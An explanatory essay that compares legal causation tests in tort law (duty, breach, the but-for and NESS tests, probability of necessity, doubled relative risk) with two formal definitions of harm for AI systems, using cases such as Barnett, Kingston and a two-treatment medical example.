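# Legal causation tests as models for defining harm by AI systems

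## The legal steps of a negligence claim and two formal definitions of harm

Legal causation is the body of rules courts use to decide whether one party's conduct caused another's injury. Many of these rules come from tort law, which covers civil wrongs, other than breaches of contract, for which a court can order compensation. In 2022 two groups of researchers published mathematical definitions of harm for AI systems that recommend drugs, drive cars or manage money. They faced a question that judges regularly answer: did this action make this person worse off, and compared with what? Judges answer it in a series of steps, whereas each formal definition combines several of these steps.

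### The five elements of negligence

Negligence is the tort of causing injury by carelessness. American law courses commonly divide a claim into five elements, which Newly Possible's *Torts notes* list as duty, breach, factual cause, scope of liability and damages. An accident in Iowa can illustrate all five. Wind blew a trampoline from a yard onto a rural gravel road, where a motorist encountered it, lost control and crashed. He and his spouse sued the trampoline's owners. The trial court rejected the claim before trial, but the Iowa Supreme Court revived it in *Thompson v. Kaczinski* (2009), in an opinion by Justice Hecht.

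The trial court had held, among other things, that the owners owed the motorist no duty, meaning the law did not require them to take care for his safety. The Supreme Court disagreed and adopted a rule from the Restatement (Third) of Torts, the American Law Institute's summary of American tort law, which state courts are free to follow. Under the rule, quoted in Tort Report's *Iowa Supreme Court Adopts Duty Analysis* (2009), anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily has a duty to exercise reasonable care. Judges can still deny or limit liability, but only in exceptional cases and for a stated principle or policy, as the Iowa Court of Appeals noted in a later decision. Iowa courts will therefore almost always find a duty in an ordinary road accident.

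Breach is conduct that falls short of the care the duty requires, such as leaving the trampoline out and unanchored when a reasonable householder would have anchored it or put it away. The American judge Learned Hand reduced such questions to a formula, B < P × L, which a bar-exam guide from Varsity Tutors reproduces. A reasonable person takes a precaution if its burden B is smaller than the probability P of the accident multiplied by the loss L. In a hypothetical case where $30 of ground anchors would remove a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $200,000 crash, the expected loss is $200. That exceeds the $30 burden, so going without anchors is careless.

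The next step is factual cause, which requires that the breach itself, not just the presence of a trampoline, made a difference to the crash or contributed to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* gives the example of a careless driver. In many legal systems, the injured person must show that the driver's negligence caused the injury, not just that the driver was being negligent when the car hit them. So the Iowa claim fails, however careless the owners were, if the wind that night would have torn the trampoline out of any anchors a reasonable owner would have used.

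Scope of liability, which older cases call proximate cause, limits how far responsibility extends once factual cause is established. *New Duty and Causation Analysis* (For The Defense, 2010) reports that the Restatement confines liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct tortious. A car crash is one of the risks that make it careless to leave a large, light object loose beside a road. If the motorist had instead stopped safely in front of the trampoline and been struck by lightning while he waited, the owners' carelessness would still be a factual cause of his injury, because he would not otherwise have been there. But the injury would fall outside the scope of liability, because lightning striking a driver is not one of the risks that make it careless to leave a trampoline unanchored.

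The last element is damage. The couple must have suffered a kind of loss that the law compensates, such as medical bills, lost wages or pain, and the court must put a figure on it. The figure depends on a baseline, the state of affairs that the court compares with the couple's actual position.

English judges consider much the same elements in a different order. In the UK Supreme Court's *Khan v Meadows* (2021), a case about a doctor's negligent advice, the lead judgment sets out six questions: (1) Is this sort of harm actionable in negligence? (2) Against which risks did the defendant have a duty to take care? (3) Did the defendant breach that duty? (4) Is the loss a consequence of the act or omission? (5) Is there a sufficient link between the loss and the subject matter of the duty? (6) Is the loss too remote, does it have a different effective cause, or could the claimant reasonably have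 avoided it? A judge following this order starts with the harm, then decides which risks the duty covers before considering breach and causation. Lord Burrows, another judge in the case, agreed with the result but found the six steps neither helpful nor necessary, and used seven questions of his own that he thought more conventional.

English courts require a claimant to prove facts on the balance of probabilities, meaning that each fact is more likely than not. American courts call the equivalent standard the preponderance of the evidence. A court that puts the chance of factual cause at 51% treats it as established and ordinarily awards the whole loss, but at 49% it awards nothing. The standard applies to each element separately, so a claimant with a 70% chance of being right on breach and an independent 70% chance of being right on factual cause wins on both, even though the chance that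 both are true is only 49%.

### Structural causal models

Factual cause depends on what would have happened if the defendant had behaved properly, which nobody observed. A structural causal model is a way to compute that outcome. It consists of variables, equations for how each depends on others, and background factors that the model does not explain.

Two variables are enough to model the Iowa crash: whether the trampoline is loose or secured, and whether a crash occurs. The background factor is the kind of night. The frequencies below are invented.

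| Kind of night | Share of nights | If the trampoline is loose | If it is secured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gale | 10% | Crash | No crash |
| Washed-out road | 5% | Crash | Crash |
| Ordinary | 85% | No crash | No crash |

One use of the model is prediction. The chance of a crash is 15% if the trampoline is left loose and 5% if it is secured. Researchers call this kind of calculation an intervention because it sets one variable by hand and calculates the rest from the equations. Anyone deciding in advance whether to secure the trampoline would want to know these probabilities, and a large enough experiment could measure them.

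A court, by contrast, knows that the trampoline was loose and the crash happened, and must decide whether securing the trampoline would have prevented it. If there is no other evidence, the calculation has three stages. The first uses what happened to rule out an ordinary night, which leaves a gale with probability 10/15 or a washout with probability 5/15. The second keeps the night as it was and changes only the trampoline, from loose to secured. The third works out what would have happened to the motorist. He gets home on a gale night and crashes anyway on a washout night, so the probability that securing the trampoline would have saved him is two-thirds. This is the probability of necessity, the probability that the harm would not have occurred without the action, given that both occurred. Because it is more than one-half, it meets the balance of probabilities standard.

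The prediction does not determine that answer. In another model, a loose trampoline causes a crash on 15% of nights, and when the trampoline is secured, a badly placed anchor rope causes one on a different 5% of nights. An experimenter would still measure 15% and 5%. But securing the trampoline would now have prevented every crash that happened with it loose, so the probability of necessity is 1. Sawant and Stensrud (2025) explain in *Counterfactual Harm* that medical trials have the same problem. A randomised trial gives the spread of outcomes under each treatment, but nobody observes the same patient both with and without it. Any comparison between what happened to a patient and what would have happened otherwise therefore depends partly on the model.

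### Harm against a default action

The first of the two definitions comes from Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*. They start from what philosophers call the counterfactual comparative account, on which an action harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, had the agent not performed it. Since "not performed it" leaves open what the agent does instead, they name a specific alternative, the default action. They also assign each outcome a utility U, a number for how well off the person is. The harm is then

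h = E[max(0, U(default) − U(actual))], given what was observed.

To calculate harm, we start with the action, the circumstances and the outcome that occurred, work out what the default action might have led to, as with the night of the crash, and average the shortfall in utility. If a safe journey has a utility of 1, a crash has a utility of 0, and the default is to secure the trampoline, the harm given a crash is two-thirds. A court would round that up to a finding of causation, while the formula keeps the fraction. Someone deciding beforehand whether to use anchors can average over all nights, which gives an expected harm of 0.1.

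The "max(0, …)" prevents cases in which the action left people better off from cancelling cases in which it left them worse off. Richens and colleagues define benefit separately, as the mirror image of harm, and prove that expected benefit minus expected harm equals the difference in expected utility between the action and the default. An agent that maximises expected utility will therefore accept any amount of extra harm in return for an equal amount of extra benefit. To make an agent reluctant to do so, they subtract λ times the harm from its utility, where the number λ sets how averse to harm it should be.

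### Harm as causing a bad outcome

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) defines harm by two conditions. First, the person's outcome must have a utility below a default utility, a level of well-being that the analyst specifies. Second, the action, rather than some alternative action, must be an actual cause of that outcome rather than of a better one. An optional third condition, for "strict harm," excludes cases where the alternative would have turned out even worse, as when a self-driving car swerves into a fence to avoid a more serious collision. The definition determines whether harm occurred in one fully specified situation. A companion paper covers amounts of harm and probabilities.

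Actual causation is a relation between two events that both happened, here an action and an outcome, and the version in the definition comes from Halpern's earlier work. Changing the action must change the outcome, though the analyst may hold chosen other variables at their actual values when testing this. The cause must also contain no superfluous parts. An example that Beckers and colleagues borrow shows why holding variables fixed matters. Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body and would have killed him had he been alive. Without the heart attack, he would still have died. But the cannonball did not in fact kill him, and if the analyst holds that fact fixed, he lives without the heart attack. The heart attack is therefore an actual cause of his death, and it harmed him if being alive is the default.

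Richens and colleagues think the allowance is too generous. They describe an officer who does not try to rescue a drowning soldier. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will shoot him if the officer does not, so he dies either way. Yet if the analyst holds fixed the fact that the first sharpshooter never fired, a rescue would have succeeded, so the officer's inaction counts as a cause of death and therefore as a harm. For cases like Batman's, Richens and colleagues instead let the analyst count only some of the causal paths from action to outcome. Beckers and colleagues reply that, with no rule for choosing the paths, this gives the analyst a lot of freedom to get the answer he wants. Both objections seem fair.

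Later work uses both approaches. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), for instance, treats them as separate families, causal and counterfactual, and applies them to an AI agent's internal model of the world, which may differ from the real world.

### The missing rule for the default

Neither definition includes a method for choosing its default. Richens and colleagues leave the default action to the practitioner. Beckers and colleagues decline to give a general method for setting the default utility. They consider disagreement about it natural and see the flexibility as an advantage.

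The choice of default can determine whether an act counts as harm. In an example both groups use, one person considers giving another a set of golf clubs and decides against it. If the default is that no clubs are given, the other person has missed a benefit but suffered no harm. Richens and colleagues then change the example so that the giver is a shop clerk and the clubs are already paid for, while Beckers and colleagues make the recipient a loyal caddy who has received a new set every season. In both versions the recipient is entitled to the clubs, so the default is that they are given and withholding them is a harm, even though the physical events are the same.

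The two groups also disagree about a doctor who follows clinical guidelines and prescribes a drug to which the patient has a rare, severe allergy. Beckers and colleagues argue that the obvious default action is the one the guidelines recommend. The doctor took that action, so the formula of Richens and colleagues returns zero harm even though the drug clearly injured the patient. Richens and colleagues answer that a default is only a point of comparison and does not imply moral approval, and that anyone who wants to know what the drug did should compare it with no drug. The reply works, but it requires users to know which question they are asking before they set up the formula. A tort lawyer would say that the patient is injured and that the doctor has probably committed no breach, and would see no conflict because injury and breach are separate elements. The lawyer also has less freedom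 to choose the comparison, since the defendant's duty largely determines it.

### Two treatments with the same survival rate

Richens and colleagues test their definition on a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom survive anyway, so overall survival is 80%. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20% through an unforeseeable allergic reaction. Survival is again 80%, so an agent that considers only survival rates has no reason to prefer either treatment.

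To find the harm, they need a model of the patients. In theirs, 50% of patients are robust (they would recover without treatment), 40% are resistant to treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to treatment 2. These traits are independent. The results per 100 patients are as follows.

| | Survive | Saved by the treatment | Die, and would have died untreated | Die, and would have lived untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
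| Treatment 1 | 80 | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| Treatment 2 | 80 | 40 | 10 | 10 |

With survival worth 1, death worth 0 and no treatment as the default, the expected harm is the share of patients in the last column, which is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2. The expected benefits are 0.3 and 0.4. Benefit minus harm is therefore 0.3 for both treatments, which equals their gain in expected survival over no treatment. Any harm aversion above zero breaks the tie in favour of treatment 1. At λ = 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7. According to Richens and colleagues, doctors also systematically favour treatment 1.

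Treatment 2 is much better than no treatment, but in every hundred patients it still kills ten who would have lived without it. The same pattern motivates *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper on systems that learn by trial and reward. The paper argues that when an action's effect varies a lot from person to person, the action can be better on average and still leave a large share of people worse off.

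The figure of 0.1 assumes that allergy and robustness are independent. If only robust patients had the allergy, all 20 people who died would otherwise have lived, and the harm would be 0.2. If only the other patients had it, the harm would be 0. Survival figures cannot narrow this range, and they leave the same range for treatment 1. We can rule out harm from treatment 1 because we know how it works: it either cures the patient or does nothing. The model also gives an awkward result for a single patient who dies after treatment 2. The probability that this patient would have lived untreated is exactly 50%, so a court that asked only whether survival was more likely than not would answer no.

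The definition of Beckers and colleagues can give quite different counts on the same model. Suppose survival is the default utility and the doctor has all three options. Of the 20 patients who die on treatment 1, 16 have no allergy and would have lived on treatment 2, so treatment 1 harmed them. Of the 20 who die on treatment 2, 16 would have lived on treatment 1, and some of those 16 would also have lived on no treatment. Each treatment therefore harms 16 patients. The treatments differ again if the analyst compares each one only with no treatment, which gives counts of 0 for treatment 1 and 10 for treatment 2. So the list of alternatives in this definition has some of the same effect on the count as the default action has in the other.

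Sawant and Stensrud would abandon the individual comparison. They favour defining a treatment as harmful if its expected utility is lower than that of standard care, which requires no guess about what would have happened to any one patient. By that measure treatments 1 and 2 are equally good, and a doctor who prefers treatment 1 needs some other reason. Their main argument against counterfactual harm is that it can rank treatments in a circle. In their invented tuberculosis example, strong antibiotics do better than going untreated for at least half of patients, weak antibiotics do better than strong ones for at least half, and going untreated does better than weak antibiotics for at least two-thirds. A doctor who changed treatment whenever the new one would help at least as many patients as it hurt would end up with a drug that leaves most people worse off than going untreated. The circle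 arises because each step uses a different point of comparison. If every treatment is compared with the same fixed default, each has a single expected harm, and ranking treatments by that number cannot produce a circle.

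## The but-for test

Courts in England and the United States usually decide factual cause with the but-for test. Section 26 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts gives the American version, under which conduct is a factual cause of harm if the harm "would not have occurred absent the conduct" (quoted in Weigand, 2019, *Tort Law—The Wrongful Demise of But For Causation*). Section 27 covers harms with several sufficient causes, where the but-for test fails and the NESS test applies.

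Most harms have many but-for causes. The Iowa crash depended on the motorist's decision to drive that night as much as on the loose trampoline. This is not much of a problem for a court, which only needs to know whether one particular breach made a difference. Some scholars still dislike the test. Leon Green complained that it takes "the eye off the ball," since jurors speculate about what might have happened instead of looking at what did. Weigand answers that courts look back at events and cannot avoid asking "what if," and quotes another scholar, David Robertson, who points out that people apply the test countless times a day, usually without noticing.

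### The watchman who would have died anyway

The standard English example is *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital Management Committee* (1968). Early on New Year's Day 1966, three night watchmen at a London college drank tea and began vomiting. At about 8 a.m. they went to a hospital casualty department, where a nurse telephoned the doctor on duty. Instead of coming to see them, he sent word through the nurse that each man should go home and contact his own doctor. About five hours later Mr Barnett, one of the three, was dead of arsenic poisoning, and his widow sued.

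The judge, Nield J, found that the hospital owed the men a duty of care and had breached it. He distinguished their case from one in which a hospital closes its doors and says it can take no patients, where it would probably owe them no duty of care. Judges still rely on his finding that the hospital owed a duty. Thomas (2018), in *Supreme Court rules that hospital receptionist owes a duty of care to a patient*, quotes Lord Lloyd-Jones, who cited it for the rule that a casualty department owes a duty to people who arrive complaining of illness, even before anyone treats them.

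The widow lost on factual cause. To apply the test, the judge had to imagine that the doctor had done his job, then work out what would have happened to the patient. Mr Barnett would have died even if the hospital had admitted him, because there was little or no chance that he would have received the antidote in time. If he had swallowed less arsenic, the same telephone call could have made the hospital liable for his death, although the doctor would have behaved no worse.

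### What the court puts in place of the breach

The doctor's breach was a failure to act, so we can't "remove" it without saying what he should have done. CLIC's *Factual causation*, a guide to Hong Kong law, gives the usual solution of asking what would have happened if the defendant had complied with his duty.

Positive acts raise the same problem less obviously. Michael Moore, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on legal causation, imagines a defendant who carelessly destroys a ship's life preserver, after which a sailor falls overboard and drowns. To apply the but-for test, the court has to suppose that she did not destroy it and decide what happened instead. Perhaps heavy seas destroyed it, or perhaps she left it alone because she had already pushed the sailor overboard. She does not destroy the life preserver in either version, but neither helps to decide the claim.

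According to Weigand, Robertson's answer is to correct the wrongful conduct only as far as the law requires. The life preserver stays on board, and the ship, the weather and the crew stay as they were. This largely settles which default action to use, a choice that Richens and colleagues leave to the practitioner. The default is what the defendant actually did, with the breach corrected.

Other people may still react to the correction. In one case that CLIC describes, an employer failed to provide a safety belt, but the claim failed because the worker, an experienced man, would probably not have worn it. The court imagined the employer providing the belt but assumed that the worker's habits stayed the same. A claim over the life preserver would involve a longer chain of events. Moore asks whether anyone would have thought to use it, thrown it in time, thrown it far enough, and landed it close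 enough for the sailor to reach. If each of these four steps had an 80% chance, given success in the steps before it, the chance of rescue would be only 41%, so the claimant would lose even though each step was likely. Unlike the events of that night at sea, an AI system can sometimes be rerun on corrected inputs, a possibility that a later section examines.

### Removing the speed or removing the journey

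When a court applies the but-for test, it matters how much of the conduct it corrects. Wright (2001), in *Once More into the Bramble Bush*, argues that the court should test only the tortious aspect of the conduct, the feature that made it wrongful. For a speeding driver, that is the excess speed rather than the driving as a whole, most of which is not wrongful.

Suppose a man drives at 45 mph where the limit is 30, and a child runs into the road. His car needs 45 metres to stop from 45 mph and 23 metres to stop from 30 mph.

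| What the driver does | Child runs out 15 metres ahead | Child runs out 30 metres ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Drives at 45 mph, as he did | Hits the child | Hits the child |
| Drives at 30 mph | Hits the child | Stops in time |
| Stays at home | No collision | No collision |

If the court removes the journey, the driver caused both collisions. If it removes only the excess speed, he caused the one at 30 metres and not the one at 15. (At 15 metres the speed may still have made the injuries worse, in which case it is a cause of the additional injury.)

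Wright objects that testing the whole conduct makes factual cause almost trivial, since a driver who had stayed at home would not have hit anyone. The later question of scope must then provide nearly all the limits on liability. He finds this mistake in the Second Restatement's rule for abnormally dangerous activities, which dropped the 1938 version's requirement that the harm result from whatever made the activity so dangerous and required only that it result from the activity. Wright wanted the Third Restatement to say explicitly that courts must look at the tortious aspect. Section 26 still refers only to "the conduct," though a comment on section 28, which appears in Open Casebook's *Restatement (Third) of Torts on General v. Specific Causation*, specifies "tortious conduct."

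Wright and Moore disagree about how far courts follow Wright's rule. Wright thinks courts have clearly rejected the whole-conduct approach, and he dismisses two contrary product-warning cases as idiosyncratic. Moore says courts only "occasionally and inconsistently" excuse a defendant on the ground that the harm did not depend on the culpable aspect of what he did.

Part of the disagreement may be about the stage at which courts exclude cases. Moore observes that testing the culpable aspect excludes roughly the same cases as testing the whole conduct and then asking whether the harm was of the kind that made the conduct wrongful. The collision at 15 metres is an exception. Hitting a child is the kind of harm that makes speeding dangerous, so a judge using the second method would hold the driver liable for a collision that would also have happened at the speed limit. Wright's version gives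 the better answer here and is the better guide for choosing a default action in a formal definition.

After choosing which aspect of the conduct to change, we must also choose when the change begins. The table assumes that the driver's speed changes only on the stretch of road where he meets the child. If he had kept to the limit since leaving home, he would have arrived later and missed the child, even in the 15-metre case. Moore discusses a similar Pennsylvania case, *Berry v. Borough of Sugar Notch* (1899), in which a speeding train reached a certain spot just as a tree fell there. He suggests that speeding was arguably not necessary for the accident, because a different illegal speed would also have avoided the tree. That argument seems wrong, because the tree would have missed the train if it had kept to a lawful speed, and the but-for test requires nothing more. The better reason for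 denying liability is that the accident was a coincidence, which is a matter for proximate cause.

### The same test inside the harm formula

The definition by Richens and colleagues turns into the but-for test under two conditions. Outcomes must be binary, so that the person either suffers the injury (utility 0) or does not (utility 1). They must also be deterministic, meaning that once the background facts are known, each action has only one possible result. There is then nothing to average over, and the formula becomes

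h = max(0, U(default) − U(actual)).

The harm is 1 if the person suffered the injury (actual utility 0) but would have escaped it under the default action (default utility 1), and 0 otherwise. If the default is the defendant's conduct with the breach corrected, a harm of 1 means the breach was a but-for cause of the injury. For Mr Barnett, the formula gives 0 − 0 = 0.

Beckers and colleagues have criticised the definition for relying on but-for causation. Richens and colleagues concede that but-for counterfactuals are not enough to identify every actual cause. In reply, they give the example of the drowning soldier and say that researchers widely use such counterfactuals in causal inference and in work on fairness.

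One example from Richens and colleagues is close to *Barnett*, but with a treatment that might have worked. Clinical guidelines require treatment 1, the doctor gives nothing, and the patient dies. They take treatment 1 as the default and conclude that the expected harm is above zero. Under their model the harm is exactly 0.6, because a patient who dies untreated was not robust, and treatment 1 cures 60% of such patients. If a bystander with no duty to the patient also does nothing, they take "no treatment" as the default, so the harm is zero. The law usually reaches the same result, because it imposes no liability for failing to prevent harm unless there is a special reason for a duty, such as having created the danger.

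### More likely than not

The figure of 0.6 lies between 0 and 1 because nobody knows whether this patient would have responded to treatment 1. When outcomes are binary but the background facts are uncertain, the harm given an injury equals the probability of necessity (PN). In the trampoline case both were two-thirds. A court should find factual cause if PN is above 0.5, and Weigand cites Massachusetts decisions to this effect. Claimants there need not rule out every other explanation if the evidence makes the defendant's conduct the more probable one. With a PN of 0.6, the untreated patient's family would therefore win.

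A high probability does not always satisfy a court, however. In *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), a Massachusetts case that Wright discusses, a driver alleged that a bus had forced her into a parked car. Her only evidence that the defendant owned the bus was a statistical probability. The court ruled this insufficient, and Wright agrees. The case concerned who did the act rather than what would have happened without it, but it shows that judges can be wary of deciding a case on statistics alone, even though in disease cases they often have little other evidence.

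### When doubling the risk is the wrong test

A study of a chemical may show that exposed people get a disease more often than unexposed people, but it cannot show which of the exposed patients would have stayed well without the chemical. According to the Restatement comment in Open Casebook, courts have dealt with this problem by using relative risk, the rate of disease in the exposed group divided by the rate in the unexposed group. They reason that if the relative risk is above 2, the chance that the chemical caused a similar claimant's disease is above 50%.

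The reasoning follows from the definition of PN. Let p₁ be the share of exposed people who fall ill and p₀ the share of unexposed people who do, so that RR = p₁/p₀. Assume that the exposure is unconfounded, meaning that the two groups do not differ in any other way that affects the disease. Then p₀ is also the share of exposed people who would have fallen ill without the chemical. Even if all of them are among the people who actually fell ill, that leaves a share of at least p₁ − p₀ whose illness depended on the chemical. Dividing by p₁ gives

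PN ≥ (p₁ − p₀)/p₁ = 1 − 1/RR.

The bound is one-third when RR is 1.5, one-half when RR is 2, and two-thirds when RR is 3. If RR is below 1, the formula gives a negative number, which is uninformative because a probability can't be below zero.

The bound is exact only if the exposure never prevents the disease. Suppose that it protects a share q of people, who would fall ill without it and stay well with it. They count towards p₀ but cannot be among the exposed people who fell ill, so more of those illnesses must have depended on the chemical. The exact value is

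PN = 1 − 1/RR + q/p₁.

The following invented figures, per 1,000 people, show how much this can matter.

| | Chemical protects nobody | Chemical protects some people |
|---|---|---|
| Ill with or without exposure | 10 | 5 |
| Ill only if exposed | 5 | 10 |
| Ill only if unexposed | 0 | 5 |
| Well with or without exposure | 985 | 980 |
| **Total ill if all are exposed** | 15 | 15 |
| **Total ill if none are exposed** | 10 | 10 |
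| **PN for an exposed patient** | 5/15 = 33% | 10/15 = 67% |

A study would find an RR of 1.5 in both columns. A court that required a doubled risk would reject every claim, which would be wrong in the second column because the chemical probably did cause each exposed patient's disease. If the study is sound and the claimant resembles the people in it, an RR above 2 guarantees a PN above one-half, so the requirement cannot lead to the opposite mistake. A doubled risk is therefore good evidence of causation, but courts should not require it. The value of q may well be close to zero for an industrial poison, but it usually isn't for a medicine, since people take medicines to prevent or cure something.

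The Restatement comment also calls a fixed threshold "usually inappropriate," mainly because the claimant may differ from the average person in the study. If her dose was lower, even an RR above 2 may not be enough. A doctor may also be able to rule out other causes. Suppose the chemical adds 5 cases per 1,000 to a background rate of 10, and a rare inherited condition accounts for 6 of those 10. For a claimant without the condition, the relevant figures are 9 cases with exposure and 4 without. PN is then at least 5/9, or 56%, although the RR in the whole study is only 1.5.

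### A death after treatment 2

Treatment 2 from the previous section is an extreme case of an exposure that both protects and kills. It reduces the death rate from 50% to 20%, so the RR for death is 0.4. The bound is 1 − 1/0.4 = −1.5, which is uninformative because a probability can't be negative, and a court applying the doubling rule would reject the claim immediately. Yet half of the patients who die after treatment 2 would have lived untreated, so PN = 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. The exact formula gives the same value. Treatment 2 saves 40% of patients, so q/p₁ = 0.4/0.2 = 2, and −1.5 + 2 = 0.5. The family still loses, but only narrowly, because PN must exceed 0.5.

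Because robustness and allergy are independent in the model, PN equals the proportion of patients who would recover untreated. Raising that proportion from 50% to 51% would reverse the result. For every hundred patients, all 20 bereaved families would win, although the drug would have made the difference in only about 10 of the deaths. Some courts avoid such jumps by awarding damages in proportion to the probability of causation, which the section on loss of chance covers.

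The independence assumption is also not always reasonable. Richens and colleagues note that it is standard in clinical trials, where researchers use it to treat the survival rate in the untreated group as the chance that a patient who died on treatment would otherwise have lived. It is reasonable for an allergy unrelated to the disease, but it can give absurd answers elsewhere. If 1% of people get a certain disease whatever they drink, independence would imply that anyone who fell ill after a glass of water had a 99% chance of staying well without it. A court needs to know something about how the exposure works before it can trust a PN calculated this way.

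The result also changes if the court compares treatment 2 with treatment 1 instead of no treatment. The survival rates are equal, so the RR is 1 and the bound is zero. But PN is 0.8, because 16 of the 20 patients who die on each drug would have lived on the other. Under the but-for test alone, the doctor's choice was probably a cause of each death, whichever drug the doctor picked. The separate requirement of breach protects the doctor, since choosing between two equally good treatments is not careless.

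Moore also reports that the law does not treat an act as a cause of a harm if the act does not raise the harm's probability, and particularly if it lowers it, even when the harm would not have happened without the act. Suppose tests after a patient's death prove that she was robust and allergic to treatment 2. She would certainly have lived untreated, so PN is 1 and the formula of Richens and colleagues gives a harm of 1. On Moore's account the doctor would still not be liable, because treatment 2 made death less likely when the doctor gave it. Moore supports this point with a criminal case, *Oxendine v. State*, and one scholarly work, so it is less certain how firmly courts would apply it to a negligent doctor.

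Courts could not apply Moore's rule by comparing a treatment with no treatment. Suppose a disease kills 50% of untreated patients, 20% of those who get the proper dose of a drug and 35% of those who get half the dose. A doctor who carelessly gives half the dose lowers the risk of death compared with no treatment, but raises it by 15 percentage points compared with proper care. If the first comparison were enough to excuse the doctor, patients could rarely sue over bad treatment that was better than none. Moore's rule is therefore defensible only if courts measure the change in probability against the same careful conduct they use for the but-for test.

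## The NESS test and harms with several sufficient causes

In *Kingston v. Chicago & Northwestern Railway* (1927), a Wisconsin case, two large fires merged and burned down the claimant's house. The railway had started one of them, and either would have destroyed the house alone. Under the but-for test, neither fire was a cause, because the house would have burned down without it, even though nothing else damaged the house. This is called overdetermination, which occurs when two or more factors are each enough to produce a harm, so none is necessary.

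American courts have generally not let defendants escape liability this way, but they have had trouble finding a test that explains why. In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (1920), a landowner said a spark from an engine had started a bog fire, which smouldered and later flared up. The railway argued that bigger fires from elsewhere had swallowed the bog fire before it reached his property. The Minnesota trial judge told jurors to hold the railway liable if the bog fire was a "material or substantial factor" in the damage. Weigand reads the case as requiring proof that the bog fire would have burned the property by itself. Wright thinks the landowner did not have to prove this. The instruction supports Wright, since the judge did not mention whether the bog fire could have burned the property alone. The disagreement matters because many harms come from contributions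 that are each too small to cause the damage alone.

### The "substantial factor" test and section 27

The phrase "substantial factor" comes from a 1911 law review article by Jeremiah Smith. According to Weigand, Smith did not object to the but-for test and wanted to use the phrase for proximate cause, as a better limit on liability than foreseeability. The American Law Institute then put it into the first two Restatements, where courts could use it to find causation in cases like *Kingston* and to ignore but-for causes that were too trivial to matter.

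These uses conflict. A juror who hears "substantial factor" may think it requires either less or more than but-for causation. The drafters of the Third Restatement dropped the phrase for this reason, and because they regard factual cause as a yes-or-no question. Another critic, John Rue, called it a "jurisprudential Rorschach blot." Even so, Weigand found in 2019 that Massachusetts courts often used "substantial factor" as the ordinary test in negligence cases.

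The Second Restatement's rule for combined causes was also too narrow, because it covered only "actively operating" forces, each sufficient to bring about the harm. Wright imagines a chain that can hold 200 pounds. Bob carelessly lets a link rust, so that the chain can hold only 150, and Carol, who does not know about the rust, carelessly hangs 220 pounds on it. The chain breaks at the rusty link. It would have broken under Carol's load even without the rust, and the rusty link would have broken even under the permitted load of 200 pounds. Neither fault is therefore a but-for cause, and the rule did not cover the case because rust is not an active force.

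Section 27 of the Third Restatement drops the requirement of active forces. When several acts occur, each counts as a factual cause if it would have been a but-for cause of the harm, at the same time, without the others. Without the other fire in *Kingston*, the house would have burned only because of the railway's fire, so the railway's fire is a cause. The same reasoning applies to the other fire, Bob's rust and Carol's excess load.

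The wording of section 27, however, does not cover *Warren v. Parkhurst*, a New York case from 1904. Twenty-six mill owners each discharged a "merely nominal" amount of sewage into a creek, and the combined stench made the claimant's land useless. No single mill's discharge was necessary for the harm, and none would have done any harm alone. The court still held that all the mill owners had caused the injury. A comment on section 27 reaches the same result by accepting as a cause any contribution that is a necessary part of a sufficient combination. In its example, seven polluters each discharge one unit, and five units are enough to cause injury.

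Weigand objects that the comment contradicts the section it is meant to explain and has little support in the cases. He has a point about the wording, but rejecting the comment would mean concluding that nobody caused the stench the landowner suffered in *Warren*.

### How the NESS test works

The comment adopts the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set." H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré proposed its central idea in 1959, building on the philosophers David Hume and John Stuart Mill. Hume held that a claim that one event caused another relies on a generalisation that a certain result follows whenever certain conditions hold. Mill added that several different sets of conditions may each be enough for the same result. Hart and Honoré still seem to have assumed that a cause must be either necessary for the harm or sufficient independently of competing causes. Wright removed that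 restriction and developed the idea into a general test in 1985.

To apply the test to a particular factor:

1. List the conditions that actually existed, including background conditions such as oxygen and dry timber.
2. Find a set of these conditions that includes the factor and was sufficient for the harm.
3. Take the factor out of the set. If the remaining conditions are not sufficient, the factor is a cause.

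One such set is enough to establish causation, even if other sufficient sets existed. For the railway's fire in *Kingston*, the set contains that fire, oxygen, fuel along the route, the absence of heavy rain and a house still standing when the fire arrived, but not the other fire. These conditions were enough to burn the house, and without the railway's fire they would not have been, so that fire was a cause. A matching set shows that the other fire was also a cause. The third step excludes irrelevant facts. If the person who lit a fire had a pink ribbon in her hair, we could add the ribbon to the set, but the set would still be sufficient without it.

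The test also deals with preemption, in which one factor produces the harm before another can. Suppose the other fire had burned the house down an hour before the railway's fire arrived. The set for the railway's fire needs a house still standing at that moment, and there was none. The railway's fire was therefore not a cause, although it would have burned the house if the other fire had not. (Whether whoever lit the earlier fire must pay the full value of a house that was about to burn anyway is a matter for the section on the baseline.)

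When the simpler tests fail, Wright proposes that jurors ask whether the conduct was part, however small, of a completed story of how the injury happened. This question is looser than the NESS test because he does not expect jurors to work through sets of conditions. Researchers who audit groups of AI agents can use the stricter NESS test, as a later section describes.

### Twenty people and a bus

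The UK Supreme Court considered a similar problem in *FCA v Arch* (2021), a test case about insurance for business losses during the COVID-19 pandemic. Some policies covered losses caused by a disease occurring within a set distance of the premises, such as 25 miles. Insurers argued that the government would have imposed the same national restrictions without the local cases. In reply, Lord Hamblen and Lord Leggatt imagined twenty people pushing a bus over a cliff when thirteen or fourteen would have been enough. No one person's push is necessary or sufficient, yet it seems right to call each a cause. The court likewise treated each case of the disease as a cause of the restrictions. Its decision concerned the meaning of insurance contracts, so it does not settle the test for negligence in England.

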